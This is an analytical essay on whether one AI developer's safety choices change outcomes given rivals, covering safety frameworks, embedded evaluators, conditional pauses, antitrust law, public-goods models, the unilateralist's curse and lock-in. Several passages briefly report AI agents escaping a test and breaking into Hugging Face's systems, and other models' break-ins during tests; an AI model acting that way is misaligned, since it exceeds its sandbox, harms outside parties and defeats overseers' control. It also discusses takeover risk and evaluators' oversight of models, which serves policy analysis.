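| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework, and days later 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish theirs |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework, a week before the Seoul deadline |
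| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes the second version of its framework |
| September 2025 | California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it |

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the document that OpenAI (2023) had just released as a responsible scaling policy under another name. The post welcomed the framework's structure but warned that its danger thresholds looked far too high, so that a model might be able to kill everyone without reaching the top level in any category. A company that copies the structure of a safeguard can still set weaker requirements.

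The order of events fits imitation, but other causes also contributed. The evaluation group ARC Evals (later METR) had tested both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, mentions that ARC Evals had recently announced research on responsible scaling policies. Both companies may therefore have taken the idea partly from the same people. Governments were also pressing for such policies. OpenAI said in its reply to the British request that it was already developing one, and Meta's timing suggests that the Seoul promise mattered more to it than anything Anthropic did.

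The effect of Anthropic's example on its rivals is hard to separate from the effect of government pressure, because the British government asked companies about "responsible capability scaling" only weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared. Officials may have got the idea from Anthropic or from ARC Evals. If they got it from Anthropic, its example caused some of the government pressure.

The best evidence of imitation is in two footnotes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In them, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Companies have little reason to credit a competitor for something they didn't take from it. OpenAI would probably have had some kind of framework by 2025 anyway, so Anthropic may only have brought it forward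 by some months and improved its details.

The framework eventually affected OpenAI's conduct. Its second version requires the company to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level for hacking. It paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to doing so. Anthropic had introduced this kind of rule, but had dropped its own general promise to stop six months before OpenAI's pause.

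OpenAI might have paused without the rule. In July it had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios quotes Altman as saying that this breach forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards it required.

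California's law requires frameworks from companies that might never have copied Anthropic's. It can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. But the law doesn't require any developer to promise a pause, and that promise would have been the most burdensome part of Anthropic's 2023 policy.

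A developer that has adopted an expensive safeguard also has a commercial motive to make it compulsory. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls on California to require monitoring of frontier models during training. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, and a law would make its competitors pay too. Such lobbying may spread expensive precautions more reliably than setting a good example.

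### Evaluators inside the companies

The second possible case of imitation is much more recent. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, whatever other companies did, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products, and would report incidents. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this access. On 16 November OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

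OpenAI had been moving toward outside testing for some time, so the two-month gap may not reflect quick imitation. It had let ARC Evals test GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described its wider use of outside assessors ten months before Anthropic's commitment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write out before answering. The pilot brought a similar practice to all four companies about half a year before Anthropic promised to make it continuous.

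OpenAI's terms for assessors became more generous between June and November. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Under the November agreements, assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's terms, announced a month earlier, also allow redactions but no veto. OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, or METR may have asked both companies for similar terms.

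The Hugging Face breach also happened between June and November, and it gave OpenAI a strong reason to invite outsiders in, regardless of what Anthropic did. METR had already published an investigation of the breach in August.

The other was government pressure. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House and the main companies settled on a further voluntary framework in August. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. The audits were to be both internal and external. Washington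 was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord was voluntary, and Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even so, a company that expects external audits to become law has good reason to start early and choose its own auditors. Amodei points out that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord came after his essay, so Anthropic may have influenced it, but a White House alarmed by the summer's breaches could easily have asked for audits anyway.

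Google and Meta would make a useful comparison. They took part in the same METR pilot and signed the same accord, but their models' break-ins during tests drew much less attention than OpenAI's. If they soon accept embedded evaluators too, the shared pressure from government will look like a better explanation than the Hugging Face breach. Imitation would still be hard to rule out, because Google and Meta can also read Anthropic's announcements.

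Even doubtful imitation can matter. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that OpenAI acted because Anthropic had. Suppose also that the evaluators raise the value of the outcome under OpenAI by 0.04, and that OpenAI accounts for half the chance that one of Anthropic's rivals is decisive. The expected improvement among the rivals is then

m = 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.005

In the earlier example, where extra care produced a net gain of 0.0075, the rivals were decisive with probability 0.65. This small m adds 0.65 × 0.005 = 0.00325, raising the net gain by more than 40%.

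### Claude, ChatGPT and Google

Rivals also respond to each other's releases, which is partly why Anthropic held Claude back in the summer of 2022. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the race by a few months at most, and may not have delayed it at all. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch a chatbot after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building one. If so, rumours about the model Anthropic was withholding helped cause the release that Anthropic was trying to avoid. Anthropic had not publicly explained its restraint, so OpenAI had no example to follow and knew only that a competitor might launch at any moment. A public explanation might have encouraged OpenAI to wait, or it might have confirmed the rumour and made OpenAI hurry more.

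Google had similar technology but had kept its conversational model, LaMDA, away from most of the public, partly because it could give false or offensive answers. ChatGPT's launch caught Google and Meta off guard (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google nevertheless opened Bard to the public in March, the same month Anthropic released Claude.

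OpenAI changed Google's conduct in about ten weeks, whereas Google DeepMind took eight months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. These are only two cases, but there is good reason to expect the difference, since a company loses customers at once if it doesn't match a rival's popular product but may lose a few recruits if it doesn't match a rival's safeguard.

Google would presumably have released a chatbot eventually, so OpenAI's release made Google act sooner and with less preparation. Premise 4 is only that a good example doesn't improve rivals, and this episode doesn't directly refute it. But the episode suggests that persuading OpenAI to wait six months might have delayed Google too. The benefit of holding back then includes avoiding the haste that a release would have caused among competitors. To get that benefit, though, someone would have had to persuade every company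 that was ready to release a chatbot first, and Anthropic's restraint alone was not enough.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

A company's own rules can also allow it to weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the framework's second version, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that statement.

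The clause in the framework itself also covers systems that another company has developed but not released, if they have "High" or "Critical" capability in one of the areas that OpenAI tracks. High capabilities significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical ones create a new kind of threat. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in that area only if it rigorously confirms that the rival lacks comparable ones, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

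That wording dates from April 2025 and appears to still be in force. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September it still judged Astra by the old one. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its new training safeguards. It does not seem to have published a replacement for the old framework by early December.

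The requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But if every careful company adopted the same clause, a single careless one could lead them all to weaken their safeguards. If five developers' safeguards were rated 8 out of 10 and a sixth's were rated 3, each of the five could in principle drop to just above 3. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of this, but each company would judge for itself whether its own change added much risk.

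The clause also makes the least careful developer a more valuable target for campaigners. If they persuaded the sixth company to improve from 3 to 6, the lowest level the clause allows the other five would also rise.

OpenAI's framework also lets rivals affect its decisions in a less visible way. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to disclose how much weight that baseline had. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 already contained an exception for cases where rivals were careless, so companies may copy each other's exceptions as well as their precautions.

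### Promises that depend on others

A developer can promise to slow down if its rivals also slow down. Such a promise can change what rivals do even if none of them admires or copies the developer.

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, are deciding whether to slow down. B will slow down once one other company has, C once two have, and D once three have. If A is also waiting for one other company, none of them slows down, although all four would be happy to do so together. If somebody persuades A to go first, B follows, then C, then D, so persuading one company slows all four. But if B is waiting for two others, A slows down alone and falls behind. Before A acts, no company has slowed down in either case, so an outsider can't easily tell which case it is.

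Under a conditional agreement of the kind Parfit considered, no company has to slow down until all four have signed, so none has to go first. The fourth signature puts the agreement into effect for all four, so the last company's decision to sign has a far larger effect than its own slowdown. The agreement is designed to link decisions that the earlier p² calculation treated as independent.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the race to the bottom on safety, in a passage Felstead quotes, as a collective action problem: everyone would gain from cooperating, but each company thinks it would do better by defecting. They argued that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so, if everyone gains a lot when all cooperate, and if it would lose little by cooperating alone, gain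 little by defecting alone, and suffer badly if everyone defected.

A company loses less by offering to cooperate first if its promise depends on its rivals doing the same. If embedded evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, they could help the companies trust each other as well as make their models safer. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on the pace of development. A frightening incident can also make companies more aware of the harm they would suffer if none of them cooperated, as the Hugging Face breach seems to have done.

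Days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The petition eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask only for help developing the tools to control the pace of automated AI research, and don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that such tools may be necessary. Each company might privately want a slowdown but carry on because it doesn't know that the others want one too. A public statement lets every company know that the others want one, and know that its rivals know this too. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

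Support for the statement varied between developers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz's post about it, quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. SpaceX's AI staff were conspicuously missing, although Musk did endorse slower development in September. An agreement that requires every frontier developer to join can fail if one stays out, however many people sign elsewhere.

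Soares, quoted in the same post, complains that the wording is too soft. He thinks outsiders will read "emerging risks" as the break-ins that have already happened, while many signatories mean AI that could replace humanity. If he is right, the signatories may later disagree about how much to slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Anthropic had gone further in June with its conditional offer to slow or pause. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among the labs with government measures, and promises more concrete proposals later.

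These offers are not yet specific enough to take effect, even if the last rival agreed. Anthropic itself says that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, and neither company has done that. A vague conditional promise is also easy to make insincerely, because a company that expects one rival to refuse can get good publicity without ever having to slow down. Outsiders could test its sincerity by asking it to name the conditions and accept evaluators who would check them.

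### The antitrust obstacle

The companies may also break the law by agreeing to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and that a joint pause looks a lot like one.

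Alaga and Schuett's proposal illustrates how the legal risk depends on the details. Under it, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated the problem and put precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk.

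| Version | How the other developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Formal agreement | They have promised each other to do so | High |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pause | Lower than for a formal agreement, but still significant |
| Legal duty | A statute requires it | Largely disappears |

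To prove that an agreement existed, a prosecutor would use the same things that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating. A safety defence might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

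Even a public offer could be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. The commission didn't allege that the rival had agreed. An AI company that announces it will slow down if its competitors do might face similar scrutiny.

Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect cooperation on safety. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, but he considers it the least likely in the near term. Until the law changes, a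 developer runs the least legal risk by slowing down alone and hoping that others follow. This approach depends entirely on rivals choosing to do the same, and a company has more reason to try it if it can hold back briefly without losing much.

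## Choices that rivals cannot undo

Some of a developer's choices make a difference even if no rival follows its example. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI soon matched the model's hacking skills. This cancelled one effect of Anthropic's decision, but it did not undo the repairs that Mozilla had made to Firefox with Anthropic's model.

Replaceability therefore applies to a particular choice and outcome, not to a company as a whole. It depends on how everyone's choices combine to produce that outcome.

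### Sums, best efforts and weakest efforts

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways individual efforts can combine to produce a public good, which benefits a whole community, including members who did not help pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount produced is the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer added the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, and the best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough.

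Suppose developers A, B and C put 8, 5 and 2 units of effort into safety, and a campaigner can persuade one of them to add 2 units.

| Who adds 2 units | Sum | Best effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| A | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 17 | 8 | 4 |

Persuading B helps only if the outcome depends on the companies' total effort. If it depends on the best effort, the campaigner should approach A, and if it depends on the weakest, C. A campaigner who spends a year on the wrong company achieves nothing and may conclude that persuading companies never works.

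Hirshleifer also showed that the tendency to contribute too little is worse under the best-shot rule, where each person can leave the work to somebody else, and much milder under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for another's failure. Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using volunteers who chose their contributions in turn. However, those volunteers all gained from the public good, while an AI company may gain more by being less careful than its rivals.

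### Widely used assistants

The overall effect of AI assistants' everyday behaviour is roughly the sum of each company's contribution, weighted by its number of users. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with AI assistants, 300 million of them with company A's. If A retrains its assistant so that one fewer conversation in every 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice, there will be 30,000 fewer such conversations a day.

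A's rivals can't bring those 30,000 back by leaving their own assistants unchanged. They would have to win over A's users, and even if 5% of the conversations moved to assistants without the improvement, the benefit would fall only to 28,500. A company with 3 million conversations a day would prevent 300 by making the same change. For this kind of outcome, a campaigner should usually go to the company with the most users, whether or not its models are the most capable.

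### Methods and warnings that everyone can use

A published safety method works differently, because every developer can adopt the best one available and ignore the rest. Anthropic described a possible example in June 2026. Agents running on its Claude models had studied how a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. If a later version does, one company's decision to publish it could improve how every company supervises its models.

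Another developer might eventually have found and published the same method. If so, the first publication is worth whatever everyone gains from having the method earlier, which could be a lot if several companies are about to train models that need it.

The difficulty, which Hirshleifer identified, is that the company that does the research pays for it while its competitors share the benefit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require developers to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and to publish nearly all of the code and results. Publication would also discourage companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research, since their rivals would get it too. One drawback noted in the proposal is that companies might keep their best production code out of these experiments, which would make the findings less relevant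 to the models that matter most.

Rivals also cannot undo a warning about a danger, since one credible warning can be enough. In the first weeks after Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with software maintainers, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Once the maintainers had that information, no competitor could withdraw it. Anthropic told them privately because a public announcement would have reached attackers too. Anyone who persuades a company to disclose a danger therefore also has to consider who hears of it first.

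### The least careful developer

Some harms can happen if just one company fails to take precautions, even if every other company takes them. Releasing open model weights is the clearest case, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

Suppose developers A, B and C each plan to publish the weights of a model that could help criminals, A in March, B in May and C in November. If none of them holds back, criminals get the capability in March. Persuading only A to hold back delays this by two months, while persuading only B doesn't delay it at all. But once A has agreed, persuading B adds another six months, because the next release is C's.

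Meta has changed its mind about open weights twice within a few months. It had built its name in AI on Llama, a family of models whose weights it published. In April 2026 it kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed (Bloomberg, *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*, 2026), though it hoped to open future versions (Quartz, 2026). By August, Meta was promoting open models again with Glimmer, a series trained to imitate Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg wrote about the disadvantages American developers face against Chinese rivals.

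Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed probably did little to delay the spread of its capabilities. Twelve days after Muse Spark's release, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model only about three months behind it on Epoch AI's index. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing models this good, persuading Meta to stay closed can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. Meta's decision would matter more if it were about to publish a model well beyond the best Chinese open model.

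A company can also be the weakest link even if it keeps its model closed. In December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, xAI gave all users of its Grok chatbot tools for making and editing images. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how people used ordinary photos posted online to make sexualised images of real people, some of them children, without their consent. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, users made and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on Musk's social network X.

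Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when people found ways to misuse Grok. But *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes an investigation that still found sexualized deepfakes in June.

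The filters at OpenAI and Google did not protect the people in these pictures, and stronger ones would not have either. Persuading xAI to keep ordinary safeguards could have prevented most of the harm. Some users would have turned to specialised "nudification" apps, but those are obscure and have no built-in social network for spreading the images. If the lawsuits' claims about the safeguards are true, premise 2 of the replaceability argument was false here, because a typical rival would have made a better choice than xAI did.

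The alleged motive is also a reason that Hirshleifer's relative optimism about weakest links may not apply. A company that trails its competitors can attract users by permitting what the others forbid. A law can remove that advantage by setting a minimum standard for every company, and an EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new rules and asks whether it should first enforce the ones it already had.

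### The unilateralist's curse

Even a developer that is neither greedy nor reckless can be the one that takes a harmful action. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any one member can act alone. Each member estimates, with some honest error, whether the action would do good. If the action is harmful, a single member who is too optimistic about it can still go ahead, and the chance that someone will do so rises with the number of people who could act.

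One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, an action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Say that publishing a certain model's weights has a true value of −1. A developer will wrongly think that publishing does good if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 16%. With N developers, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

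1 − (1 − p)^N

If developers are unbiased and each is independently right 84% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 16% with one developer, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

If a campaigner persuades one of the four never to publish, the chance that somebody does falls from 50% to 40%. It falls much further if all four require a higher estimated value before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad actions are equally common, four people who can each act alone should go ahead only when they estimate the value at 1 or more, rather than above zero. Each developer then publishes the harmful model only if its error is greater than 2, and the chance that anyone does so drops to about 9%. The higher threshold sacrifices little benefit, because if publishing had a true value of +1, there would still be a 94% chance that at least one of the four went ahead.

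Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share and discuss their information, or each can consider what being the only one in favour would imply. A developer about to publish could reason that if several competitors with equally good models have all decided against publishing, they may have noticed something it has missed.

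The model assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research may all make the same mistake, in which case each additional developer adds less risk. Commercial motives, however, increase the risk, because a company that profits from publishing will publish even when it estimates that the public benefit is low.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that most unilateral action has turned out well, and quotes a concession from the paper it criticizes that history does not clearly support that paper's principle. Scientists and journalists have often been right to publish what their colleagues wanted to keep quiet. This record is a reason not to defer to the majority on everything, but it is less reassuring about open weights, because a developer cannot correct a mistake it discovers after publishing them.

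### When a lead becomes permanent

None of Hirshleifer's rules depends on timing. Some outcomes, though, may depend on who acts first, so that later efforts don't count even if they are better. For example, when two companies want to register the same name, the first to register it gets it. If building very advanced AI is like that, only persuading the company that gets there first changes the outcome, and it does so for everyone.

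The argument that a short lead could become permanent starts from the fact that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

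Suppose better AI speeds up research so that a company's AI capability doubles every three months, from 1 unit to 2, then 4, then 8. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, the gap in capability also doubles every three months, from 1 unit to 2 and then 4. At some point, three months might be long enough for the leader to do something that the rival can't reverse once it reaches the same level. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage in this way, though he is thinking more of a country or a group of allies than a company.

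*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models a related question with two economies. The leader starts ahead in technology, AI adoption and hardware. These advantages then shrink as the follower imitates and invests, or grow as each reinforces the others. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions about the strength of these effects. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them, and this share was nearly the same for a three-month head start as for a two-year one. But a longer head start made the eventual gap more extreme. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

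These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, which were wide for effects that nobody has measured, so they are not probabilities. The pattern is more informative. In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, a lead in AI technology tended to increase by itself. The gap in those runs took about ten years on average to reach that size, so in most of them the leader did not win in a few months. Waiting was still dangerous for the follower, because after the leader had become five times richer, a strong package of measures against it prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of these runs, compared with 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology.

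A rich or powerful leader could still lose its position later, as past empires have. The standard account of how AI might change this is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far less uncertain afterwards. The feature can keep changing, as long as the range of possible long-run outcomes has narrowed.

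MacAskill summarises other researchers' account of how AI might enforce a constitution. A dominant power would train an AI system to enforce it, and either give the system control over the police and army or make their robots obey the same rules. It would store copies of the system in many places so that no single attack could destroy it. As working versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Unlike human rulers, the system would not die and be replaced by successors who disagreed with it.

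Nobody would need all of this technology at the start. A government that could hold power for ten years might use that time to find a way to hold it for twenty more, and then forty. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity and thinks it may already be possible.

Even a permanent outcome makes a difference only if something else would otherwise have happened. MacAskill applies this to human extinction. He thinks that if people died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. Preventing extinction would then mostly determine which species' civilisation occupies the future, and the value of preventing it would depend on how ours compares with its replacement. A company that claims it must reach advanced AI first has to compare itself with its rivals in the same way.

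### What could keep a lead from lasting

Leads in technology have usually faded. An essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that Britain lost its industrial lead despite trying to keep it, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that the gap in AI capability could be closed. However, past inventions did not improve themselves, so these examples are weaker evidence about a period when AI does most AI research. The essay leaves open whether rivals will still be able to close the gap.

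Rivals can also advance by copying the leader's work. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind in capability but would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of its progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using American algorithms. A leader that races ahead with poor security may therefore speed up its rival too. The group thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing down while it improves security. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that blocking these practices and closing gaps in export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, the length of the lead depends on government policy as well as the skill of the leader's researchers.

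Limited computing power could slow the leader down as well. An AI system may propose a thousand experiments when there are only enough chips to run ten. In the projects that Sytsma drew on, new chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years and data centres take 1.25 to 5.5 years. Anthropic acknowledges that the supply of chips or electricity may be what limits progress. But scarcity can also protect a leader that already owns most of the chips. In Sytsma's model, some leaders pulled away by spending their extra income on hardware, even without self-reinforcing research.

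States are the last obstacle, and probably the largest for a single company. A government is unlikely to let a company on its territory become more powerful than itself. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. A government with that much authority could take control of a company's lead without ending it, and the state's leaders would then make the decisive choices. But they would be using a system the company had already trained, so the company's earlier choices might still matter.

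Together, these objections make it unlikely that a company a few months ahead could lock in its own rule. They apply less well to a government that controls several such companies, because it has its own army and can restrict exports and protect the models from theft.

### A test for whether rivals can undo a choice

For a rival to undo a developer's choice, several things have to be true at once. The rival must act before the outcome is settled, and it must have whatever the action requires. What it does must cancel the effect of the developer's choice instead of leaving that effect in place. And the rival must be going to do it whatever the developer decides. A choice therefore makes a difference that rivals can't undo if it meets any one of these conditions:

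1. The developer's lead is longer than the time the outcome takes to settle.
2. The developer controls a scarce asset that its rivals lack.
3. The choice adds to what others do.
4. The developer has a casting vote in an agreement.

The repairs to Firefox met the first condition because Mozilla finished them within weeks. Space launch may soon meet the second condition. In an interview for Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized unclaimed resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. SpaceX also owns a frontier AI developer, and no other AI company could soon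 reverse a decision by Musk about who may use SpaceX's rockets.

Better behaviour by a popular assistant meets the third condition, and so does a safety method that nobody else would have published. Withholding a model's weights usually does not, because the effect lasts only until another company releases the weights of a comparable model.

The casting vote is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that when an outcome needs everyone's cooperation, any one member can block it, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If four developers each independently have a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. A campaigner who persuades the only holdout secures the whole agreement, but only because the other three were willing.

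This test identifies where persuading one company would have an effect, but not whether that effect would be good. The holdout's refusal passes the test just as its signature does, because either one decides the outcome.

### Delaying a training run

A delay by one company does not add to anything its rivals do, and chips are not scarce enough to stop the other leading American developers from training. The leading developers are two or three months apart, which is long enough to fix a security problem but far too short to solve alignment. A delay by one company alone is therefore worth asking for only if the company has something specific to finish in that time.

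Casting the deciding vote for a joint slowdown is more promising than delaying alone. Anthropic favours giving the world a way to slow down, as Scientific American reported, and the last company to sign such an agreement would bring it into effect. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures for a national slowdown, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. On those figures, the last signature would lower the risk by 35 percentage points, whereas a six-week delay by Anthropic alone postpones dangerous capabilities by days.

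A lone delay could also have a large effect if the first company to automate AI research can make its lead permanent, because a few weeks may then decide which company that is. Whether the effect was good or bad would depend on who moved into first place. People who think that short leads are decisive must therefore accept that it matters whether a company gives one up.

### Changing a model's guiding document

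If somebody persuades Anthropic to change the part of Claude's constitution about users who seem to be in danger, competitors can't alter what Claude then does, and few customers would leave over it. The change therefore has an effect that rivals don't cancel out. The size of that effect depends on how many people use Claude and on how well training makes the model follow the text.

That effect lasts only until Anthropic rewrites the passage, which it might do within a year. It could last much longer if the company proved decisive and its models helped to design their successors. If, for example, Anthropic had a 25% chance of being decisive, and in that case a 10% chance that the passage or something descended from it would still guide its models and carry over into whatever followed, the chance of a lasting effect would be 2.5%, compared with close to zero for an ordinary corporate policy.

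*AGI and Lock-in* describes constitutions that a ruler deliberately makes permanent. Today's guiding documents are very different, but authors don't always know how long their work will last. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have shaped the very long run without technology to lock in their values, if the country that builds advanced AI still holds a version of those values.

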